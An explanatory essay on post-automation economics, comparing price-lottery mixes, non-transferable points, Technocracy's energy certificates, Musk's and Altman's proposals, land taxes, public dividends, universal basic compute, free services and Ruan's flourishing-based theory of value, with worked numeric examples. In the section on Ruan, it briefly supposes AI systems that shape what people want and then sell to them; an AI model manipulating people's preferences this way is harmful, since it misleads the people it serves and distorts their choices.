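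### Mixing prices with rationing

Later economists asked what an organiser should do if it can see some facts about people but not how badly off each one is. Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, found that the answer depends on how willingness to pay relates to what the organiser values. A market works well if the patients who would benefit most from a treatment also tend to offer the most for it, but some form of rationing may be better if they tend to offer less because they are poor.

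*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) shows that the best method can combine the two. Suppose a city has 100 identical flats. Fifty rich people would each pay up to 10 for one, and 150 poor people would each pay up to 4. In an ordinary market the price is 4. All the rich people get flats, and each pays 6 less than the flat is worth to them. Fifty poor people get the remaining flats, but they pay the full amount the flats are worth to them.

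The city could instead sell 50 flats at 6.50 and give the other 50 away by lottery. A flat is worth 10 to a rich person, so entering the lottery, with about a one-in-three chance of winning, would be worth about 3.30 on average. Buying a flat leaves them 3.50 better off, so the rich buy. The poor enter the lottery, and 50 of them get a flat free.

| | Market price of 4 | Sale at 6.50 and free lottery |
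|---|---|---|
| Benefit kept by the rich | 300 | 175 |
| Benefit kept by the poor | 0 | 200 |
| Revenue | 400 | 325 |

The same number of rich and poor people get flats in both cases, but the poor keep 200 more in benefit. The city does not have to check incomes, because the rich identify themselves by paying to avoid the lottery.

The example works because the two groups differ only in wealth. If the people who would pay 10 were instead keener on living in the city, the lottery would help people who had no special need of help. This is why Akbarpour and colleagues would leave most everyday goods to the market. They also find that giving a good free to everyone in a poor group is never best if the organiser could give that group cash instead. They expect a sale to be better when the buyers are companies, because the public can put the revenue to better use than the companies can.

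### Equal points and unequal needs

Points could remove the influence of wealth. Song considers a publicly owned resource, such as land, that people can obtain only with points they cannot sell. Each person's share of the land equals their share of all the points, so people with equal points get equal amounts of land.

Equal points lose value if some people need more land than others. Suppose Ana wants land three times as strongly as Ben, and there are 100 units. Total satisfaction is greatest when she gets 75 and he gets 25, but equal points give them 50 each. By Song's measure, the equal split is as bad as destroying about 12 of the 100 units and dividing the rest in the best way. A money market could do better if Ana also had more to spend, but it could do worse than equal points if she had much less. Giving out points according to stated need would encourage people to exaggerate, as with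 the last house by the sea.

In this case, both people spend all their points on land because the points have no other use, so their bids don't show how much they want it. Food banks reveal what they want when they bid, because they can't use shares spent on cereal to buy pasta or next week's formula.

Some business schools come closer to this by giving each student a fixed budget of points to bid for popular courses. But a student has only a few chances to use them, so mistakes are hard to make up for. A student with 1,000 points might bid 900 for a course that 200 would have secured, and then lose another course for lack of 300. Points left over at graduation are worthless, so final-year students have no reason to hold back.

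A computer can do the bidding instead. Students report how much they value different timetables, and the computer looks for prices at which each student gets the best timetable they can afford and no course is too full. The budgets have to differ slightly. If two students both have 1,000 points and want the last place in a course, both can afford it at 1,000 and neither can at 1,001. If one has 1,001, a price of 1,001 gives that student the place. Economists call this approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists it among the main theoretical results in market design. The Wharton School in Pennsylvania adopted a system of this kind in 2013.

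### Could points allocate land, energy or compute?

Prendergast thinks shares work for food banks largely because more than a million pounds of food arrive each day and the food banks expect to keep operating for years. A food bank that loses an auction can try again the next day. Electricity and compute are also supplied continuously, so repeated auctions would suit them fairly well. They would suit land less well, because a family cannot move house every time somebody outbids it. The points would have to buy long leases, and a mistake in the first auction could last for decades.

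People might also hoard points. Suppose 100 people each receive 10 points a day for electricity and save half of them. After 100 days they have saved 50,000 points in total, while the whole group receives only 1,000 a day. If they all spend their savings on one freezing evening, anyone without savings will be outbid. At Feeding America, unspent shares earn no interest, and a food bank stops receiving new shares once it has 200,000. A similar cap on electricity points would limit hoarding, but it would also discourage people from saving for a winter when they will need more power.

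It would be hard to stop people from reselling compute points. Feeding America can stop food banks from selling shares for dollars because there are only about 200 of them and it knows them all. But someone with compute points could secretly run a company's programs for cash. If a state allowed this, the points would work much like a cash payment. Poor people would gain income, and most of the compute might go to companies. That could be good if the aim is to share out the value of compute, but not if the aim is for everyone to use it.

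Points also do little to fund new supply. Feeding America can use a high price for cereal to decide which companies to approach, but the price gives a cereal company no reason to donate more, because the company cannot spend shares. Chicago Booth reports that discount shops have begun to buy surplus food that companies used to give away. The quality of donations has fallen, and some of the richer food banks have largely stopped bidding. Similarly, a high points price for electricity would show that another power plant was worth building, but the money to build it would have to come from elsewhere.

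One answer is to let companies pay money while households use points or receive a basic ration. The state would then have to decide how much power goes to each group, and no price would show whether a megawatt-hour was worth more in a home or in a data centre. The separate auction proposed for data centres in the PJM region has the same weakness.

Setting the budgets would probably cause the most conflict if individuals used this system. Food banks voted for it and share the aim of feeding poor people, and their budgets are based on poverty figures that no single food bank can easily change. Individuals would bid for themselves, and many could make a plausible case for extra points because of illness, children, a cold climate or a promising invention. Whoever judged those claims would largely determine how much each person could obtain, as wealth does in an ordinary market.

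## Proposals for sharing out what AI produces

Feeding America gives food banks shares to bid with, so their purchasing power does not depend on wealth, but bidding still decides who gets each truckload. Most proposals for sharing the output of an automated economy likewise change how much people can spend but keep prices for land, energy and compute. A few would replace those prices with decisions by engineers or officials.

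| Proposal | What people receive | Can they sell it? | What allocates land, energy and compute | What tells producers what to make | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy certificates | An equal energy allowance | No | Engineers' plans | Records of purchases | Appointed engineers |
| Land tax or public fund | Cash | Yes | Prices | Sales | Legislators set the rates |
| Share of compute | Processing time | Yes | Prices | Sales | Whoever supplies the chips |
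| Free basic services | Services such as transport and health care | No | Mostly prices | Use and complaints | Officials choose the services |
| Digital commons | Free copies | No need | Prices | Use | Users and funders |
| Flourishing accounts | Nothing directly | – | Prices, within limits | Sales and measures of well-being | Voters, experts and the people affected |

### Energy certificates

In the 1930s, a North American movement called Technocracy proposed to abolish money and give everyone an income in energy. Factories stood idle during the Great Depression while people went without goods those factories could have made. The movement's engineers concluded that wages could no longer distribute what machines produced.

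Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934) was the technocracy movement's textbook. A later copy, *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), describes a plan in which a central body would work out how much energy the continent could use over the next two years. It would set some aside for new factories, houses, roads, schools and hospitals, and divide the rest equally among all adults. In the course's example, each adult gets 100,000 kilocalories a day, or about 116 kilowatt-hours. The price of each product would be the energy used to make it.

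People could not sell, give away or save their certificates, which would expire after two years. The course blames much of what had gone wrong on people being able to save and transfer money. It argues that saving leaves goods unsold and slows production, while transfers let money collect in the hands of those best at getting it, who can eventually buy control of the whole system.

When somebody bought a pair of shoes, the shop would cancel a certificate and record the item, the energy used to make it, and the buyer's age group, sex, region and occupation. A central office would total these records daily, and factories would replace what people had taken. If people had an allowance equivalent to 4 billion tons of coal but used only 3 billion, the other billion would stay in the ground. This is a reasonable way to tell producers which ordinary goods to make, because people would choose freely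 between shoes and radios.

Engineers would allocate scarce inputs, and other engineers would appoint those engineers, as in the Bell telephone system, which then had about 300,000 technical staff. The course argues that physical facts would determine most decisions, since a circuit that violates Ohm's law will not work no matter who orders it. But a law like Ohm's does not determine whether copper should go into telephones or hospitals.

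The movement answered that such choices would matter little because there would be enough of everything. Fezer (1938) accepts in *The Energy Certificate* that the certificate is "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions". Fezer also limits it to things that people consume. Nobody could buy a factory or even a car, though people could pay to use a car by time and distance. Someone with an idea for a new machine would therefore have to persuade the engineers to build it.

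### Musk's forecast that money will lose relevance

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has brought energy money back into public debate. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk told *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots would make more goods and services than people could consume. He argued that money would then no longer matter, since people want it only to buy goods and services.

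However, Musk does not expect all scarcity to end. In a podcast interview transcribed in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, he called energy "the true currency", because no government can create it by passing a law. Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026) reports that he wrote in June 2026 that mass and energy would replace dollars. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that currency would still exist but people would measure it in power, mass and energy, according to RIA Novosti's *Маск заявил, что традиционные деньги в будущем потеряют значение* (2026). Musk added that people confuse the allocation of resources with personal consumption, which soon reaches a limit.

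That distinction makes the forecast more plausible. World After Capital's *Scarcity* similarly calls something scarce only when there is less of it than people need. If machines met everyone's needs, most people might rarely have to think about money, but somebody would still have to decide what the machines should do next. Mises Institute's *The End of Scarcity* points out that even a civilisation that captured all its star's energy would face such choices.

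### Why energy cannot price land or chips

One version of "energy as currency" is Technocracy's plan, in which the price of each product equals the energy used to make it. According to the course, that price "can be changed only by changing the process". Suppose a flat by the sea and a flat inland take the same energy to build and heat, so each costs 20 kilowatt-hours a day. If 1,000 households want the 100 flats by the sea, the price cannot rise to reduce demand. Officials would have to allocate the flats by queue, by lottery or by their own judgement.

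Chips raise the same problem. An H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is only about 5 per cent of the chip's rent of about $2.74 an hour. If people paid only for energy, the 116 kilowatt-hours in the course's example would buy each adult about 83 chip-hours a day, enough to run more than three chips day and night. There are nowhere near enough chips for that.

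In general, suppose that a good uses *e* units of energy, *s* units of land and *k* units of compute. The value of what else those inputs could produce is

λ*ₑe* + λ*ₛs* + λ*ₖk*

where each λ is the shadow price of an input. Energy certificates count only the first term. That works if land and compute are so plentiful that their shadow prices are zero, or if every good happens to use them in the same proportion to energy. Otherwise it steers people towards goods that use little energy but a lot of something scarcer, as counting only power did in the earlier planning problem.

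The other possibility is to quote ordinary market prices in energy, as people once quoted them in gold. The flat by the sea could rent for 60 kilowatt-hours a day and the one inland for 20. This could work, but it would be a market with a new kind of money. A kilowatt-hour would also be an awkward unit, because its value depends on when and where it arrives, as Spain's electricity prices show.

Musk's addition of mass is a partial improvement. Webull's *Elon Musk Says Economy Will Be Measured in Energy, Not Money* reports that he treats energy and mass as separate scarcities in practice, even though they are equivalent in physics. But a factory manager who could save a tonne of copper by using 3 more megawatt-hours needs to know how much energy the copper is worth, and that exchange rate is a price. It would differ between copper and sand, so mass is not a single unit either, and neither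 energy nor mass measures how desirable a piece of land is.

### Altman's tax on companies and land

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks that money will still matter in ten years and that AI is more likely to concentrate wealth than to spread it, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). But Altman forecast very large price falls in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* says the essay considers what happens if AI pushes the price of many kinds of labour towards zero.

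In one example from Altman's essay, robots use solar power and local materials to build a house on land "you already own", so the house costs little more than renting the robots. Someone who owns no land would save on the house but still have to pay for the site.

According to minami's *Summary* of the essay, Altman proposed an "American Equity Fund" that would tax companies and land. Large companies would hand over 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. Altman estimated that within a decade this could give every American adult about $13,500 a year if companies and land both roughly doubled in value. If the public kept all the shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after 27.

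### How a land tax can leave rents unchanged

Suppose a town has 100 identical plots of land and 100 households of four people. People want 100 plots at a rent of 1,000 a month, but only 80 at 1,200.

The town now charges each landowner 800 a month, whether or not the plot has a tenant, and divides the money equally among its 400 residents. If the landowners all raise the rent from 1,000 to 1,200 to pass on part of the tax, 20 plots stand empty, and their owners still owe 800 each. Those owners cut their rents to attract tenants, and the others have to follow until rents are back to 1,000 and every plot has a tenant again.

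| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent that a tenant pays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monthly amount that the owner keeps | 1,000 | 200 |
| Monthly payment to each resident | 0 | 200 |
| Value of a plot at 5 per cent interest | 240,000 | 48,000 |

The price signal is the same as before, and only the income has moved. (The residents may spend some of their new income on land, which would raise the rent somewhat, but the landowners now have less to spend.)

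The main objection, shown in the last row, is that the tax takes four-fifths of the plot's value from whoever owns it when the town announces the tax. Somebody who had just borrowed 200,000 to buy a plot would owe far more than it was worth, while the seller would lose nothing. A lower rate or a gradual introduction would reduce the loss. If interest rates were 5 per cent, Altman's tax of 2.5 per cent would take a third of the rent and reduce the plot's value to 160,000.

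Officials also have to estimate what each plot would rent for without its buildings. If they set the tax too high for plots with good buildings, people have less reason to build. In Loudoun County, part of a site's value comes from its place in line for a grid connection, and officials would have to decide how much of that value the developer had created by applying early. Under a tax of 100 per cent, an owner would keep none of the rent and so would have no reason to look for the tenant who could make the best use of the plot.

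### Public funds and cash dividends

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. AI companies would partly finance the fund, which would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates from industry sources that companies might donate 1 to 5 per cent of their shares. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require them to transfer 50 per cent. Sanders wants to pay people $1,000 a year from the government's stake, according to a headline in Fortune.

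Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund could pay out 4 per cent of its assets each year, it would need $8.5 trillion. Half of the AI companies' shares would be worth that much if the companies were worth $17 trillion in total. At that valuation, a fund with 5 per cent of the shares could pay each person about $100 a year.

Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, complains that such plans leave the shares with the government and do not say how citizens would receive any money. This seems too harsh on Sanders's plan but fairer to OpenAI's paper, which says only that the money "could be distributed directly to citizens". People who depended on AI companies' profits might also oppose safety rules or taxes that reduced those profits. A fund that owned a broad range of companies would weaken this incentive,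 since many of those companies would benefit from cheaper AI.

Cash leaves people free to buy what they want, and producers can see from their spending what to make. The traditional worry is that recipients will work less, but that matters much less if machines do the work. In an earlier experiment that Altman helped to fund, about 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

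The more serious objection after automation is that the money will go to the owners of things in fixed supply. Suppose a national fund pays 800 a month to each household in the town with 100 plots, and each household is willing to spend 100 of it on extra rent for a plot. The number of plots hasn't changed, so the rent rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The landowners gain an eighth of the new money without supplying anything extra.

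The payment is still useful because the households have 700 to spend on goods that machines can make more of. If the land tax took 80 per cent of the rent, residents would also get back 80 of the extra 100. Dividends and land taxes therefore work better together than either does alone, although they do not create more land.

The investor Vinod Khosla, who has long predicted that AI will bring abundance, told Musk that money would lose its importance only if politics allowed it, as Lichtenberg reports. Khosla favours a universal basic income but does not assume that governments will adopt one. Goods can be very cheap for years before a law helps people with no income buy them.

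### A share of compute for everyone

In 2024 Altman suggested an alternative to cash that he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or give to a cause such as cancer research, according to TechSpot. In 2026 he said he believed in universal basic income less than he once had, and proposed collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", Weeks reports.

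If each of about 260 million American adults received ten H100-hours a month, the scheme would need about 3.6 million chips running continuously. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, each share would be worth about $27 a month. If the rent fell to $1, the share would be worth $10. The income of anyone who sold their share to buy food would therefore depend on a single, unstable price. That price could stay low permanently if chips became plentiful, which might happen just when many people had lost their wages.

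The best reply is that cheap compute should also make many other things cheap. A share of compute also protects access to AI. If companies bid the rent of a chip up to $10 an hour, someone given ten hours of chip time could still run an AI assistant for ten hours, while someone given $27 in cash could rent the chip for less than three.

Resale matters because people's needs differ. A film-maker might want 500 hours in one month and none in the next, and a farmer might never use any. If people can resell their shares, the scheme works much like a cash payment; otherwise, much of the compute may sit idle or go to unimportant tasks. A share that worked only with one company's models would give that company a lot of power, since it could reduce the value of everyone's share by changing its limits or withdrawing a popular model.

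### Free basic services

Governments could also provide some things free to everyone. In Technocracy's plan, Fezer wanted to supply a minimum of housing, local transport and public health without charging certificates for them.

Free provision guarantees that people get a particular thing, whereas people given cash may spend it on something else or find that the price has risen. For the PJM household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak, the yearly cost of capacity rose from about $32 to $356. A fixed payment of $32 would have covered less than a tenth of the later bill, while a guarantee of 3 kilowatts would have covered all of it, with taxpayers paying the difference.

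The usual objection is that people use too much of anything free. Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to supply, and a household would use 10 kilowatt-hours a day at that price and 15 if it paid nothing. Each extra kilowatt-hour is worth between nothing and 20 cents to the household, or 10 cents on average. The extra 5 therefore provide 50 cents of benefit but cost a dollar to supply, a net loss of 50 cents a day.

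A limited free allowance avoids most of this waste. If the first 8 kilowatt-hours are free and each one after that costs 20 cents, the household has the same reason as before to stop at 10. A household that needs only 5 may still use all 8, but the supplier could pay it 20 cents for each free kilowatt-hour it doesn't use. The allowance would then be nearly the same as cash, except that its value would change with the price of electricity.

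Overuse is also a much smaller problem for some services than for others. Few people want more surgery than they need, and showing a recorded lesson to another viewer costs nothing. Overuse is a bigger problem for electricity, crowded buses and doctors' time, because one person's use leaves less for others.

The state can make a service free to its users while keeping prices elsewhere. A free clinic can rent its building and buy its power in ordinary markets, so its managers can see what other users would pay for them. But the managers have no price for the care the clinic provides, so they have to judge it by the number of patients, their health and their complaints. Officials would have to choose which services to make free and how good they should be. Someone who wanted a larger home instead of free transport could make that choice if given cash, but not if given the service.

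### Free access to goods that anyone can copy

Some critics of intellectual property would remove prices only from non-rival goods such as software, films and the formulas for drugs. They argue that these goods are scarce only because the law lets owners exclude people, so a price above zero doesn't reflect real scarcity. World After Capital gives the extreme example of a company that owns the atmosphere and charges everyone to breathe.

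The critics accept that creators need to recover their fixed costs, but object to income beyond that. They would like overlapping groups of users and public bodies, rather than private owners, to manage these goods as commons. They take this idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water without selling them or handing them to the state. They also support a basic income or basic services, because people still have to pay for things like rent even when software is free.

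Limiting creators' pay to their fixed costs is difficult when some projects fail. Suppose a company develops ten drugs at a cost of 100 each, and only one works. If it can earn only 100 from that one, it loses 900 overall and will probably not try again. The payment would have to cover the failures too, and somebody would have to judge which failures had been worth attempting. Many of the successful commons that Ostrom studied were small enough for members to watch each other. It is unclear whether the same methods could work for software with billions of users, although the Linux operating system is an encouraging example.

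AI fits this proposal only in part. Anyone could copy a free model, but people would still need a price or some other method to allocate the chips that run it.

### Valuing output by human flourishing

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that cheap machine intelligence will make prices a poorer guide to what is good for people. Ruan would instead value an action by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The measure covers health, relationships, security, freedom to choose and the state of the natural world. Ruan would also take into account who gains, and would rule out some losses whatever the benefits to others.

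Part of Ruan's case concerns AI systems that influence what people want. If a system persuades people to want something and then sells it to them, high sales are poor evidence that it has made them better off. Prices could then mislead producers even if everyone had the same purchasing power.

Ruan imagines two firms that use the same AI to halve the human work they need. One dismisses staff, monitors the rest more closely and gives the gains to shareholders. The other shortens working hours, shares its profits and helps people retrain. The first may report higher profits in the short run, but the second may do more for human flourishing. Ruan proposes that firms report these effects alongside their financial results, and that investors be able to reject a profitable project that does serious harm.

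The theory does not include a formula for combining the different kinds of benefit. Suppose a city has enough power for one of two AI projects. A tutoring service would improve learning by 6 points and health by 1, while a nursing service would improve learning by 1 and health by 4. If both count equally, tutoring scores higher, by 7 to 5. If health counts double, nursing scores higher, by 9 to 8. Ruan accepts that people will disagree about such weights and wants the disagreement to be public. Debating the weights in public is sensible for a city choosing between two projects, but it could not guide the millions of smaller decisions that prices now help people make.

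Ruan would still have markets allocate land, energy and other scarce things, within limits that voters set. The theory is therefore a way to judge taxes, dividends and free services by their results, not a replacement for prices.

One objection to the measure is that it lets experts tell people how to live. Ruan replies that relying on what people buy is not neutral either, because it favours those with more money and whoever shapes their tastes. Ruan would also include people's freedom to choose and their own reports of their lives in the measure. This reply is fairly strong when officials decide how to spend public money, but weaker if they use the measure to stop people from buying things they want.

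Another objection is that firms and officials will learn to improve the numbers without improving people's lives, as Soviet managers did with output targets. Ruan recommends independent audits and sets of indicators that change over time, but concedes that these would only reduce the problem.

Governments and powerful groups could also choose weights that suited them. Ruan suggests rights of appeal and rules that expire unless legislators renew them, and admits that no theory of value can replace a constitution. The danger is smaller than under Technocracy's plan, because anyone officials treated badly could still buy land, power or chips from somebody else. With energy certificates, the officials who refused a request would belong to the only organisation that could meet it.
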